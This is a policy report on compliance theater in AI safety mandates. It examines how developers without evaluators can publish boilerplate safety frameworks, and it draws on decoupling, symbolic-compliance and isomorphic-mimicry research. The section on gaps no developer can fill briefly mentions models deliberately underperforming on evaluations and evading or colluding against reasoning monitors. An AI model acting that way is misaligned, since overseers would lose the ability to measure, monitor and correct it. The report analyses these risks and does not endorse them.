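# Compliance theater when AI safety mandates exceed a developer's capacity

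## What compliance theater is and which safety duties AI developers face

Compliance theater means producing the visible signs of meeting a safety requirement without the practice it is meant to bring about. For AI developers, the visible sign is usually a document. Suppose two companies each publish the sentence "We evaluate our models for severe risks before release." The first has a team of security engineers and biologists who spend weeks testing whether a new model could give real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the head of that team can delay the launch. The second has forty engineers, all busy with the product, and none would know how to design such a test or interpret its result. A few days before launch, one of them spends an afternoon typing alarming questions into the model, which refuses most of them. The sentence is not quite false at either company, since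 the second did carry out an evaluation of a kind, but readers can't tell from it which company did the thorough testing.

Sentences like this one appear in safety frameworks, the policies developers publish on how they identify, measure and limit severe risks from their most capable models. This sentence is close to pure boilerplate, meaning text that is general enough to fit any developer and commits its author to nothing anyone can check. It names no test, no tester and no result that would stop a release. If the first company had promised to give three outside specialists thirty days with each new model, and not to release any model that gives a novice working instructions for an attack, a regulator could have asked about those promises, and the second company could not have copied them without lying.

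A mandate is a safety requirement that a law places on a developer or, more loosely, a public commitment that others press it to sign. Capacity is what the developer needs to carry out the safety measure by the deadline: staff, expertise, tools, money, access, and the authority to act on test results. A company with plenty of money can still lack capacity if the people it needs to hire are scarce and the deadline is next month.

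Compliance theater does not have to be deliberate, although the word "theater" suggests that it is, and some cases probably are. The engineer at the second company may sincerely think that an afternoon of questions counts as an evaluation. A thin document does not prove compliance theater, since a developer may do careful work but describe it badly, or withhold details for security or to protect trade secrets.

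### Three reasons for leaving a safety measure unused

The effect of mandating an existing safety measure depends on why a developer isn't already using it. For example, a developer may not run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could give substantial help with severe harm, because it doesn't know about the test, doesn't want to run it, or is unable to.

If a developer does not know about a required test, such as a dangerous-capability evaluation, the mandate's main effect is to make the developer aware of it, for example when someone in the legal department reads the rule and asks the engineers what the test is. A fine adds little in this case, and a good guidance note might have worked as well.

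Penalties are meant for a developer that has the people to run the test but would rather skip it and ship two months earlier. A fine, or the embarrassment of breaking a public promise, makes skipping the test worse for the developer than running it. Because the team is already in place, the work can start the day management changes its mind.

Inability is harder to deal with, because the same fine penalizes a developer for not having an evaluation but does not give it anyone who can carry one out. When the deadline comes, the developer can hold back its model, admit that it has not met the requirement, or publish a document that describes evaluation in general terms. Publishing the document is far cheaper than the other two options. A lawyer can draft it in days, using other companies' frameworks as templates, and if the people overseeing the rule only read documents, it also satisfies them.

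This report tests the thesis that a mandate suits a developer that is unwilling to comply, but produces paperwork rather than safety when the developer is unable to.

This thesis is open to doubt, most seriously because capacity is partly a matter of choice. A rich company without evaluators has decided to hire other people, and a rule with a long enough lead time may be what makes it hire evaluators. Over several years, then, inability becomes hard to separate from unwillingness, so the thesis is strongest where the deadline is short, money is tight or specialists are few. For some risks, nobody may yet have a reliable test, in which case the whole field lacks the ability and hiring will not solve the problem. Inability and unwillingness can also coexist, as when a developer lacks the staff and is content to lack them.

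If safety frameworks are thin because developers lack capacity, thin frameworks should come mostly from developers short of people and money, and should improve when those developers get help. Thin frameworks from the richest developers would count against this explanation.

### The duties in order of date

The duties that matter here arrived within three years. Two are voluntary, and the rest are law.

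- In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organizations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These are voluntary, and each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.
- In July 2025 the EU's Code of Practice appeared. It is a voluntary code through which providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks, like those behind chatbots) can show that they meet the EU's AI Act, which is law.
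- On January 1, 2026 California's Senate Bill 53, known as SB 53, took effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted. It is a law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.
- On August 2, 2026 the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models. By the account of Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.
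- On January 1, 2027 New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect. It is a law on much the same pattern as California's. The state opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10, 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

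Illinois has since also adopted such a law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the Seoul text in an online archive of AI laws and policies, sets out what signatories promise to do. They are to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. They are also to set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a developer must take a set action. In the extreme case, they will not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the threshold. A company can keep that promise only if it can tell whether its model's risks are below the threshold, which takes the sort of team that the second company in the example does not have. The first signatories ranged from Google, Amazon and Microsoft to start-ups such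 as Cohere and Inflection AI, and all agreed to the same wording. The number later grew to 20, and outside graders have since given most of the leading companies poor marks for keeping the commitments, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and codes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The Seoul commitments also address capacity. Signatories promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the commitments and to assign "sufficient resources" to the job. But they are again to prove this by publishing a framework, where a developer short of evaluators can claim to assign sufficient resources as easily as it can claim to evaluate its models.

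Voluntary and binding duties overlap more than the list suggests. A provider can decline to sign the EU's Code, as Meta did, but it must still comply with the AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, explains that a provider outside the Code has to show by other adequate means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's one by one. It may also face more requests for information than a signatory does. In California, a developer chooses what to put in its framework, but once it has published the framework, the state can fine it up to $1 million for each failure to comply. A company that wrote its framework to honor a voluntary promise made in Seoul may now be legally required in California to follow much the same text.

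In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's lawmakers wrote that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that reporting had to become mandatory because not all of them were reporting consistently and sufficiently. New York's lawmakers gave the same reason almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Mandatory reporting is a sound remedy if the developers who reported poorly were withholding information. Neither legislature considered in its findings whether some of them had little to report because they had been unable to do the safety work. California's lawmakers did write that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and both laws require only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish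 a framework. The companies covered by this requirement are therefore among the least likely to be short of money, though they may still lack other things they need to comply.

### Why a document can stand in for the work

CSIS compared nine texts and found that each calls for the developer to write and publish its own safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds, the use of outside assessors and model security. New York's law is a little stricter because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics. Neither statute sets a threshold, names a test or requires a minimum number of evaluators.

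Lawmakers had reasons for not writing detailed rules. AEI argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than such rules can follow. CSIS similarly says the EU worded the AI Act's duties broadly and left the specifics to a code of practice because generative AI was too new. Developers also know their own models better than any legislature does. A rule that fixed one test in 2024 would probably have been out of date by 2025, and companies could have trained their models to pass that test.

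The drawback is that the duty's content depends on what the developer knows how to write. Imagine that the second company grows large enough for SB 53 to cover it but still has no evaluators. It publishes a framework, and before it releases a model it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes the risk assessments it carried out under that framework and states the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If the company wrote a framework promising only that staff would "consider severe risks as appropriate", then a short summary of an afternoon's questions is an accurate account of what the framework called for, and "none" is an acceptable entry for outside evaluators.

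SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about the developer's compliance with its own framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that advertises a thirty-day test by outside specialists and never holds one therefore risks a penalty, while a company that promises almost nothing risks much less. This gives a developer without the capacity to test at least as much reason to write boilerplate as to test, even if officials enforce the law to the letter. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch", with transparency as the means of ensuring safety, which can work where a developer has safety practices to disclose.

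Europe's new powers differ in letting the Commission examine the model as well as the paperwork. Illinois made third-party assessment compulsory, as CSIS reports, after California and New York dropped similar provisions from their bills. In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes thinks developers have too much freedom to set their own standards. His May 2026 bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would have the office that administers the RAISE Act write minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028.

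## What a developer needs in order to do what its safety framework says

Most safety frameworks have the same parts, so we can list the work a developer takes on by publishing one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that 12 companies had published by December 2025. All 12 describe safeguards for released models, some kind of oversight and a way of updating the document. Nine set thresholds, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Only seven say they will try to draw out a model's full ability when they test it, which is among the promises that take the most work to keep. The other five are Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. A shortage of staff may explain the omission at a start-up like Magic, but probably not at a company as large as NVIDIA.

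### From a threat to a test

A developer begins with threat modeling, which means tracing the steps someone could take to cause severe harm with a model's help and finding the ones where they would fail without it. For a biological weapon, this takes people who have handled dangerous microbes and people who know why past attackers failed. Some of what they know is secret or too dangerous to publish. These experts produce a short list of abilities to test for, such as helping a beginner work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong.

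A developer with no such people can still copy the usual risk categories, which according to METR are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and the reasoning behind them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores frameworks against a list of criteria, quotes one company's rule that a risk is worth tracking if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. Any company could easily adopt that rule, but applying it requires someone who knows what attackers could do with older tools, such as those of 2021, because "net new" means that those tools could not have enabled the same harm. Judging only the text, the study gave the same framework 0% for finding risks that are not yet on the list, because it describes no procedure for letting testers explore a new model without a fixed target.

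Once the developer knows which abilities matter, it has to build and run tests for them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what this takes: computing power, access to the model and sometimes to its internal workings, test questions, software for running and scoring the tests, and lasting funding. The developer also needs people skilled at elicitation, which means getting the model to do its best. They give the model tools, rephrase the task, let it try many times and use a version that has not been trained to refuse. Without this work, a low score may only reflect poor elicitation.

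The *AI Safety Index* (2025), a report card from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, includes companies' answers to a question about one form of elicitation, in which a developer trains a copy of its model to excel at dangerous tasks and then tests the copy. xAI and OpenAI had done none, though OpenAI had tested versions of its models that do not refuse requests and considered this enough for models whose weights it does not release. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, ticked the box for comprehensive testing in at least three areas. The reviewers nevertheless gave it an F for risk assessment, and the institute urged it to publish its evaluations. Zhipu may well have done the tests, but a company can tick the box without having the biologists needed to do them.

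### One biological-risk evaluation at two companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, each set a threshold near the point where a model could give someone with basic scientific training serious help toward a biological weapon. To check a new model against such a threshold, a large laboratory might have biologists turn the threat model into several hundred questions and write the answers. They would restrict access to both because even an answer key can contain dangerous information, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Engineers would prepare a version of the model that does not refuse, connect it to search and to laboratory software, and run every question many times. The biologists would then grade the long answers against those of human experts.

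The next step is an uplift trial, which measures how much the model adds to what people can do without it. The laboratory recruits people with little knowledge of biology, gives them all internet access and half of them the model as well, and asks everyone to plan the same task. Graders then score the plans without knowing who had the model. Suppose 5 of 10 people with the model produce a workable plan, against 2 of 10 without it. Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favor about one time in six. The laboratory needs either more participants or a statistician who will tell management that the result is inconclusive.

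According to METR, Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, included trials with novices, tests of whether the model could automate work toward acquiring a pathogen, and LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic was the only one of seven companies to have run biological-risk trials with human participants. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have afforded such trials but had not run them, though they reported substantive tests of other kinds.

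The forty-engineer company described earlier has no biologist to help it apply the same threshold. One of its engineers can download LAB-Bench and obtain a score of, say, 60%, but she has no idea whether that is alarming. She can also type in dangerous questions. If the model refuses, she learns only that it refused that wording, not what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. If it answers, she can't tell whether the method it describes would work. The company can still write, "We assessed the model for biological risk using industry benchmarks and red-teaming, and found no evidence of significant uplift," though a company that had never looked for evidence could also truthfully say it found none.

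Better-staffed companies also often omit the reasoning that links a test to a risk. One of the institute's reviewers complained in 2025 that it was "usually absent", even though three of the companies had done substantive testing.

### Thresholds, safeguards and the power to stop

To set a threshold, a developer needs people who can judge how likely and how severe the harm would be at a given level of ability, and which test result would show that a model has reached that level. Microsoft grades models from low to critical, where "high" can mean a "meaningful uplift" to a PhD-level expert working on a novel weapon. A small company could copy that scale without knowing how to measure a meaningful uplift. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of five large developers, including Microsoft, with international risk-management standards and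 found that developers often don't give reasons for their thresholds. Even numerical thresholds need a procedure that connects them to decisions about release. xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports no such procedure there.

A developer needs engineers to train the model to refuse harmful requests, build filters that screen questions and answers, and watch for misuse after release. It also needs skilled people to try to break these safeguards, because otherwise it does not know how strong they are. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *International AI Safety Report* that attackers who crafted inputs to get around a model's safeguards succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries, on models released up to July 2025. A developer without testers can switch on a ready-made filter and write that it applies "layered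 safeguards". That may be true, but the developer has not measured how often those safeguards fail.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, need protection because a thief who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. Protecting them takes security engineers, strict limits on which employees can access the weights, and outside specialists who try to break in. Brundage and colleagues describe a mature market for ordinary security certificates, whereas outside checks on the protection of model weights are far less developed. A developer can therefore buy a genuine certificate for its business systems, and appear to have protected its weights, without knowing whether a capable intruder could steal them. Eleven of the 12 companies in METR's comparison cover weight security in their frameworks, but Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which weight security was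 the voluntary commitment companies kept least well.

Stopping a release takes little scarce expertise, but it does require someone with the authority to say no and test results that arrive while there is still time to delay the launch. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive together make the final judgment on some safety measures. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Hiring more evaluators would not solve the problem at either company. At a start-up, the founder may be chief executive, head of product and safety officer at once, and this arrangement can be listed in the framework as a governance committee.

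### How many people can do the work

Risk-management standards stress that a company must give the work enough resources, and the EU's Code of Practice asks the same of its signatories. Ziosi and colleagues found that most of the five frameworks they studied were vague about resources or didn't mention them. Outsiders therefore have to guess, although some figures exist. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Fuller counts have gaps. A reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a tally of the field's workforce, objected that it included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic and OpenAI. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies in 2026 how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, OpenAI and Anthropic named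 their teams but gave no numbers.

| Organization | Staff | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 3 safety engineers, 1 person on product safety | July 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
| Z.ai | 10 or more, all on product safety | July 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Apollo Research, an outside evaluator | about 15–20 | January 2026 | Brundage and colleagues |
| METR, an outside evaluator | about 21–50 | January 2026 | Brundage and colleagues |
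| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | more than 100 technical staff | January 2026 | Brundage and colleagues |
| All specialist outside evaluators of frontier AI | probably a few hundred | January 2026 | Brundage and colleagues |

xAI had four people on safety while it was rich enough to train a frontier model, so its shortage may have been a choice. A year later the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Its 2026 grades for risk assessment show how far the leading laboratories are ahead of the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades depend partly on what a company discloses, and they do not simply follow wealth, since Alibaba is one of China's largest companies.

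Outside evaluators mostly work under confidential contracts, which may be why the price of a single evaluation seldom becomes public. The UK institute's budget gives a rough idea of the cost. Brundage and colleagues put its annual funding at £66 million, or at most £660,000 per member of technical staff, including computing, administration and all other expenses. At that rate, a team of ten would cost up to £6.6 million a year. That is less than 2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for California's and New York's framework duties, but it might equal the entire payroll of the forty-engineer company.

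A small company could try to use outside evaluators instead. These evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often only days, as Brundage and colleagues describe, and they lose some of that time to usage limits, software faults and models that change mid-test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders often receive too little information about the model. It proposes three levels of access, from sending questions and reading the replies up to examining the model's internals with comprehensive documentation. The deeper levels also require work from the developer, because someone has to set up the access without exposing the weights.

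Evaluators cannot test everything, so they choose partly by how risky a system seems and how much they expect to learn from it. A small developer is therefore probably a low priority. Brundage and colleagues want mandates to reflect a realistic estimate of how many audits the field can supply, and they warn that "asking the impossible" encourages corner-cutting.

Much of the supply is also in a few rich countries. Adan and colleagues found that Kenyan researchers wrote tasks and translated test data for a 2025 joint test of AI agents by national safety institutes, but found no record of them running the models. The researchers are credited as co-authors of the results, but this does not establish that they could have repeated the evaluation on their own. Likewise, a company's participation in someone else's tests does not establish that it could run them itself.

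### Gaps that no developer can fill by hiring

The forty-engineer company could in principle run a sound uplift trial, because specialists from organizations that have run such trials could do one for it or teach its staff. A developer can fix that kind of shortage with money, hiring or borrowed experts, but not when nobody has a reliable method.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Part of the difficulty is statistical. If testers try 300 times to get dangerous help and fail every time, the true success rate could still be about 1%, since the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly three divided by the number of tries. A determined attacker can also try hundreds of times. The calculation also assumes that attackers will use the testers' methods, but a new trick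 might work every time. Bengio and colleagues add that developers have no clear method for deciding how much risk is acceptable or for linking a model's abilities to that level.

The shortage of methods is most serious for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. A biological-risk evaluation tests a tool that a human might misuse, but in a loss-of-control evaluation the model itself may undermine the test, for instance by deliberately performing badly to seem less capable. A developer could hire people to research the problem, but they would have no proven safeguard to install.

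Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that developers write as if this gap were much smaller than it is. The essay reviews five frameworks in versions up to March 2025 and belongs to a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI. An evaluation shows only the least a model can do, so a model that fails a dangerous task in testing may still be capable of it. Yet developers choose their protections as if a model that stays below a threshold in testing were below it in fact. To show this, Collman, Rogero and Brewer insert missing qualifiers into the frameworks, such as "we believe" where Anthropic wrote that its current standard "is appropriate" for all its models.

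The paper finds that none of the five companies sets out a way to estimate how likely its tests are to miss a dangerous ability, how likely its safeguards are to fail, or how much risk remains. It suggests that competitive pressure may be part of the reason, since an honest estimate might frighten investors and lawmakers, but it offers only a guess at the mix of motives and mistakes.

Collman and colleagues use Google DeepMind's plan for models that might deceive their developers as an example. The version they reviewed had a single safeguard, automated monitoring of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They ask what would do the monitoring, since a model might evade a weaker monitor or collude with a copy of itself. They credit DeepMind with identifying the danger and admitting that monitoring can fail, but they find no estimate of how likely it is to fail.

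They propose that developers publish such estimates, as NASA does for catastrophic failures. One objection is that a developer with no method would have to invent the figure, and publishing an invented "0.1%" would be compliance theater. They answer that even a guess can be useful if critics can attack it and the developer updates it. That is convincing as long as the developer must also explain how it arrived at the figure, which they do ask for. The argument about confidence depends only on the premise that tests miss things, so readers can accept it without sharing the authors' view that superhuman AI would most likely end in disaster.

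Developers have since revised their frameworks. Google DeepMind's now covers misalignment and internal use of models, and Meta's has provisions on loss of control. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, a category that includes plans for keeping advanced AI under control. Google DeepMind received a D and the other six companies an F. Reviewers also questioned the reliance on studying a model's internals and reading its reasoning, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

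Copying the leaders would not give a smaller developer a proven way to keep control of AI systems, since even a framework that combined the best provision from every company would lack one. If a developer is asked under a law or code how it mitigates loss of control, an honest answer today would describe research, partial safeguards and the conditions under which the company would stop. A developer that writes only that its mitigations are "appropriate" is claiming knowledge that the largest laboratories do not have.

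## How documents come to replace safety practice

Suppose a law gives the forty-engineer company six months to begin testing its models for severe risks and to publish a safety framework that describes the tests. None of the chief executive's engineers can run the tests, and the two biologists she tries to hire join larger laboratories. After four months she still has no tester, so she hands the job to the company's lawyer.

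The lawyer works from larger developers' published frameworks and a consultant's template, and within a week he has a draft with headings for threat models, thresholds, safeguards and governance. He then looks for promises the company could be caught breaking. He changes the template's "We will run an uplift trial with at least 40 participants before each major release" to "We will use appropriate methods, which may include human studies." This is sound legal advice, because a company that can't run a trial should not promise one, but it removes the only sentence that would have told an engineer what to do.

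An official receives the framework along with many others. She checks it against a list of the topics the law requires and finds a passage on each. To judge whether the thresholds make sense, she would need the kind of expert the company failed to hire. Her office has none either, so she accepts the framework.

Her acceptance changes the company's incentives. A month earlier, the chief executive had a legal reason to keep looking for a biologist. Now hiring one would add a salary and bring no legal benefit, and it could cost the company far more if the biologist ran a proper test and found something alarming. The company stops looking, and the next year the lawyer updates only the dates in the framework.

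Nobody in this invented case has lied, but the outcome depended on every step. With two years' notice, the company might have found its biologist, and an official who asked for the records of the last three tests would have learned in an afternoon that there were none. The individual steps are familiar from research on schools, employers and governments, and that research also helps explain why the arrangement can last for years.

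### Why the gap between policy and practice can last

Decoupling is sociologists' term for a lasting gap between an organization's formal policies and what its staff do. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organizations keep adding departments, programs and procedures that have little effect on daily work because having them brings legitimacy. People share beliefs about what a proper organization has, such as a personnel department or a research unit, and an organization that has these things gains trust, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve its work. Meyer and Rowan call such beliefs myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking them against results. The parts are also easy to obtain because other organizations have already designed them. AI developers can now take such parts from published safety frameworks.

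When an organization that has adopted such a policy checks its work closely against the policy, it creates a problem for itself by putting the shortfall on record. Meyer and Rowan describe several ways of avoiding this. Managers delegate the work to professionals and don't supervise it. They make goals vague, collect little data on results and make inspections ceremonial. A hospital reports how many patients it treated rather than how many it cured. An AI developer could similarly report how many evaluations it ran and leave out how likely they were to catch a dangerous ability.

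Few people object, because each assumes that the others are doing their jobs. Meyer and Rowan call this the logic of confidence and good faith. At the forty-engineer company, the lawyer may assume that the engineers are testing something, while the engineers assume that whoever wrote the framework is taking care of it. The official assumes that a company would not publish a framework without people to carry it out. Any of them could find out by asking, but asking would embarrass a colleague and create work for the person who asked.

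The theory also helps explain why developers so rarely admit that they can't yet do the work. Meyer and Rowan point out that when an organization promises to reform, it places its proper structure in the future and so makes its present structure illegitimate. A developer that writes "we expect to be able to test for this by next summer" has told the regulator that it does not comply today, an admission its competitor avoids by writing a vague paragraph.

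Decoupling is not always harmful. In the hospitals and schools that Meyer and Rowan had in mind, committed staff often make things work informally behind the official procedures. A good evaluation team might likewise run better tests than its company's framework describes. Decoupling is more dangerous at a developer without evaluators than in those hospitals and schools, because the developer has nobody to do the work informally.

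How far an organization can decouple depends on how easily outsiders can judge what it produces. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with high school graduates, who are much harder to discredit in court. AI models resemble both. Customers notice within days if a model writes bad code, but no one can tell whether it could help a novice make a weapon until someone competent tests it. We should therefore expect some companies to manage their products strictly and their safety policies loosely. This difference can change, because societies can sharpen or blur the standards by which they judge a product. Better tests for dangerous capabilities would make a model's safety easier to judge.

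*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) reconsiders the theory for a period in which outsiders press organizations harder to do what their policies say. It accepts that a gap between policy and practice can come from a lack of will or capacity, and it describes a second gap, between practice and its purpose, which opens when an organization does exactly what it promised but achieves little by it. If the forty-engineer company promised to run a public biology benchmark before every release, and did so, an auditor would find no fault, even though nobody at the company could interpret the score. Pressure to match practice to policy can thus lead a company to promise whatever it can already do.

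A gap between a firm's stated policy and its practice isn't always planned, though outsiders tend to assume it is. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms facing identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where the parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without anyone intending it. This suggests that a thin safety framework is weak evidence of bad faith, but the study is better evidence about intent than about incapacity, because multinationals can usually afford the staff they need.

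### How the symbols become the standard

Vague laws make the lawyer's task easier, and in time his wording may influence what the law means in practice. The best-known research on this concerns workplace discrimination in the United States. The Civil Rights Act forbade employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination. *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, draws on a 1992 article by the sociologist Lauren Edelman to recount how employers had to work out what the term meant and how to measure their own compliance. Many wrote antidiscrimination policies and set up grievance procedures.

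Such measures can amount to symbolic compliance, in which an employer adopts structures that signal respect for the law without necessarily changing how it treats people. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) argues that these structures then influenced the law itself. Employers' lawyers pointed to grievance procedures, judges grew used to seeing them, and courts began to treat having one as a sign of compliance. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law governs help set the standard by which courts judge them.

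In a review of the book, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec identifies three conditions that favor symbolic compliance in Edelman's account: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries between the rule and the firm. She finds all three in financial regulation, and they are easy to find in AI regulation too. Statutes ask for "appropriate" measures, nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen, and lawyers draft the frameworks. California's SB 53 even shows a hint of legal endogeneity, since lawmakers built it around a kind of document that the leading developers had already chosen for themselves. The danger is that an official who is unsure what counts as an adequate threshold may later look for the answer in the frameworks her office has already accepted.

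The comparison has limits. An employee who loses a job through discrimination can sue, which gives a court the chance to examine whether the employer follows its policy. When a model poses a severe risk, there may be no complainant until the harm occurs, so AI law offers fewer such chances. Treating staff fairly also required little scarce expertise. Edelman's research therefore supports the claim that a policy can replace a practice and win official approval, but it can't show that a lack of capacity is the cause.

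Documents can still be useful. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the research to AI, along with lessons from disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It describes documentation as necessary to a working safety process, but warns against treating it as a "talisman" that proves the process works. Documents help when people use them to settle requirements, decide on deployment and investigate failures. An aircraft's flight recorder, for example, is valuable because investigators retrieve it after a crash and regulators act on what they learn. Kroll and colleagues add that a large amount of irrelevant or incorrect paperwork can be worse than none, and that whether AI documentation improves how people communicate and reduce risk still needs testing. One way to check whether a particular developer uses its framework is to find out if anyone opened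 it during the last decision to release a model.

### Copied forms and premature demands

Research on poor countries' governments addresses the problem of inability more directly. In *Capability Traps?*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) ask how governments can spend decades on reform and gain so little ability to carry out their own policies. One of their answers is isomorphic mimicry, which means copying the outward form of organizations that work and thereby hiding the fact that the copy doesn't function as they do. The phrase comes from biology, where a harmless species can gain protection by resembling a dangerous or inedible one.

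Their follow-up, *Looking Like a State* (2012), gives the example of Mozambique, which rewrote its budget laws and installed a modern information system. By aid donors' criteria, its financial management ranked above that of every African country except South Africa and Mauritius. But it averaged a B for changes in form and a C for putting them into effect, and what happened to money after the budget passed remained largely obscure. Officials said that the new systems required management skills they did not have and that nobody had asked them what they needed. In the Solomon Islands, a foreign aid mission paid for a multimillion-dollar courthouse that the courts used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

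Pritchett and colleagues trace this to the fact that an organization can earn legitimacy either by showing results or by pointing out that it does things the way successful organizations do. If the second is enough, staff gain little by solving problems and are safest doing things the approved way. Donors encourage this, because a new law or a training course is easy to report at the end of the year. A regulator that counts published frameworks is in much the same position.

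The other answer is premature load bearing, in which demands placed on an organization before it can meet them weaken the capability it already has. Pritchett and colleagues compare this to driving a heavy truck across scaffolding because it looks like a finished bridge. The scaffolding collapses, and the builders are worse off than if they had waited. The argument depends on distinguishing how well an organization performs under ideal conditions from how well its performance holds up under stress. For example, some armies look superb on parade but fall apart in battle, while others with poorer equipment keep fighting.

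Stress here means the gap between what a rule asks of employees and what is in their own interest. A customs officer is under little stress when all imports are taxed at the same low rate, and under much more when rates are high and there are many exemptions, because importers will then pay well for a false classification. If stress exceeds what the organization can withstand, people may stop using even the skills they have, which Pritchett and colleagues call a rout. They conjecture that performance collapses suddenly rather than declining steadily. Their case studies and cross-country comparisons make the mechanism plausible but do not isolate it from other causes of failure.

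At an AI company, the damage could begin with workload. Suppose that three security engineers spend Friday afternoons trying to break their company's model and usually find something to fix. A new mandate then requires the company to report on ten risk topics, and management assigns the report to the same three engineers because they know most about risk. They spend the next quarter writing, and the Friday sessions stop. The company now has a report but less safety practice than before the mandate. If one of the three finds a serious flaw a week before a launch on which everyone's bonus depends, the company also faces stress in Pritchett and colleagues' sense.

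Mimicry and premature load bearing also reinforce each other. If every framework on file looks complete, lawmakers have no sign that some companies can't meet the requirements, and they may add more.

Philipp Krause's *Of Institutions and Butterflies* (2013) argues that Pritchett and colleagues are too hard on copying. In the late nineteenth century Japan modeled its postal service on Britain's, its police on France's and its army on Prussia's, and they served it well because it adapted them. Governments often can't tell exactly why a foreign institution works, so imitation is a reasonable way to begin. Even insincere copying can be rational, as when a government writes the strategy paper that lenders demand in return for debt relief.

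Krause is most critical of what he calls institutional ventriloquism, in which outside advisers plan and carry out reforms for a government too fragmented to act on its own. He cites a study of eight countries recovering from conflict. Seven tried to introduce multi-year budgeting, often while officials were still struggling to make the annual budget credible, and only one succeeded. In his terms, consultants who write a safety framework that nobody at the company could follow are practicing ventriloquism, while a developer that starts from a competitor's framework and revises it after its own tests is learning by imitation.

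Pritchett and colleagues accept that washing hands may reduce infection even among people who have no idea why, and that a good vaccine needs no local reinvention. So the value of a copied safety measure depends partly on how much understanding it takes to make it work. A small developer that copies a rule requiring two people to approve any access to its model weights gets some protection at once if its systems enforce the rule, but it gets none from a copied threshold that it can't measure.

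### What carries over from states to companies

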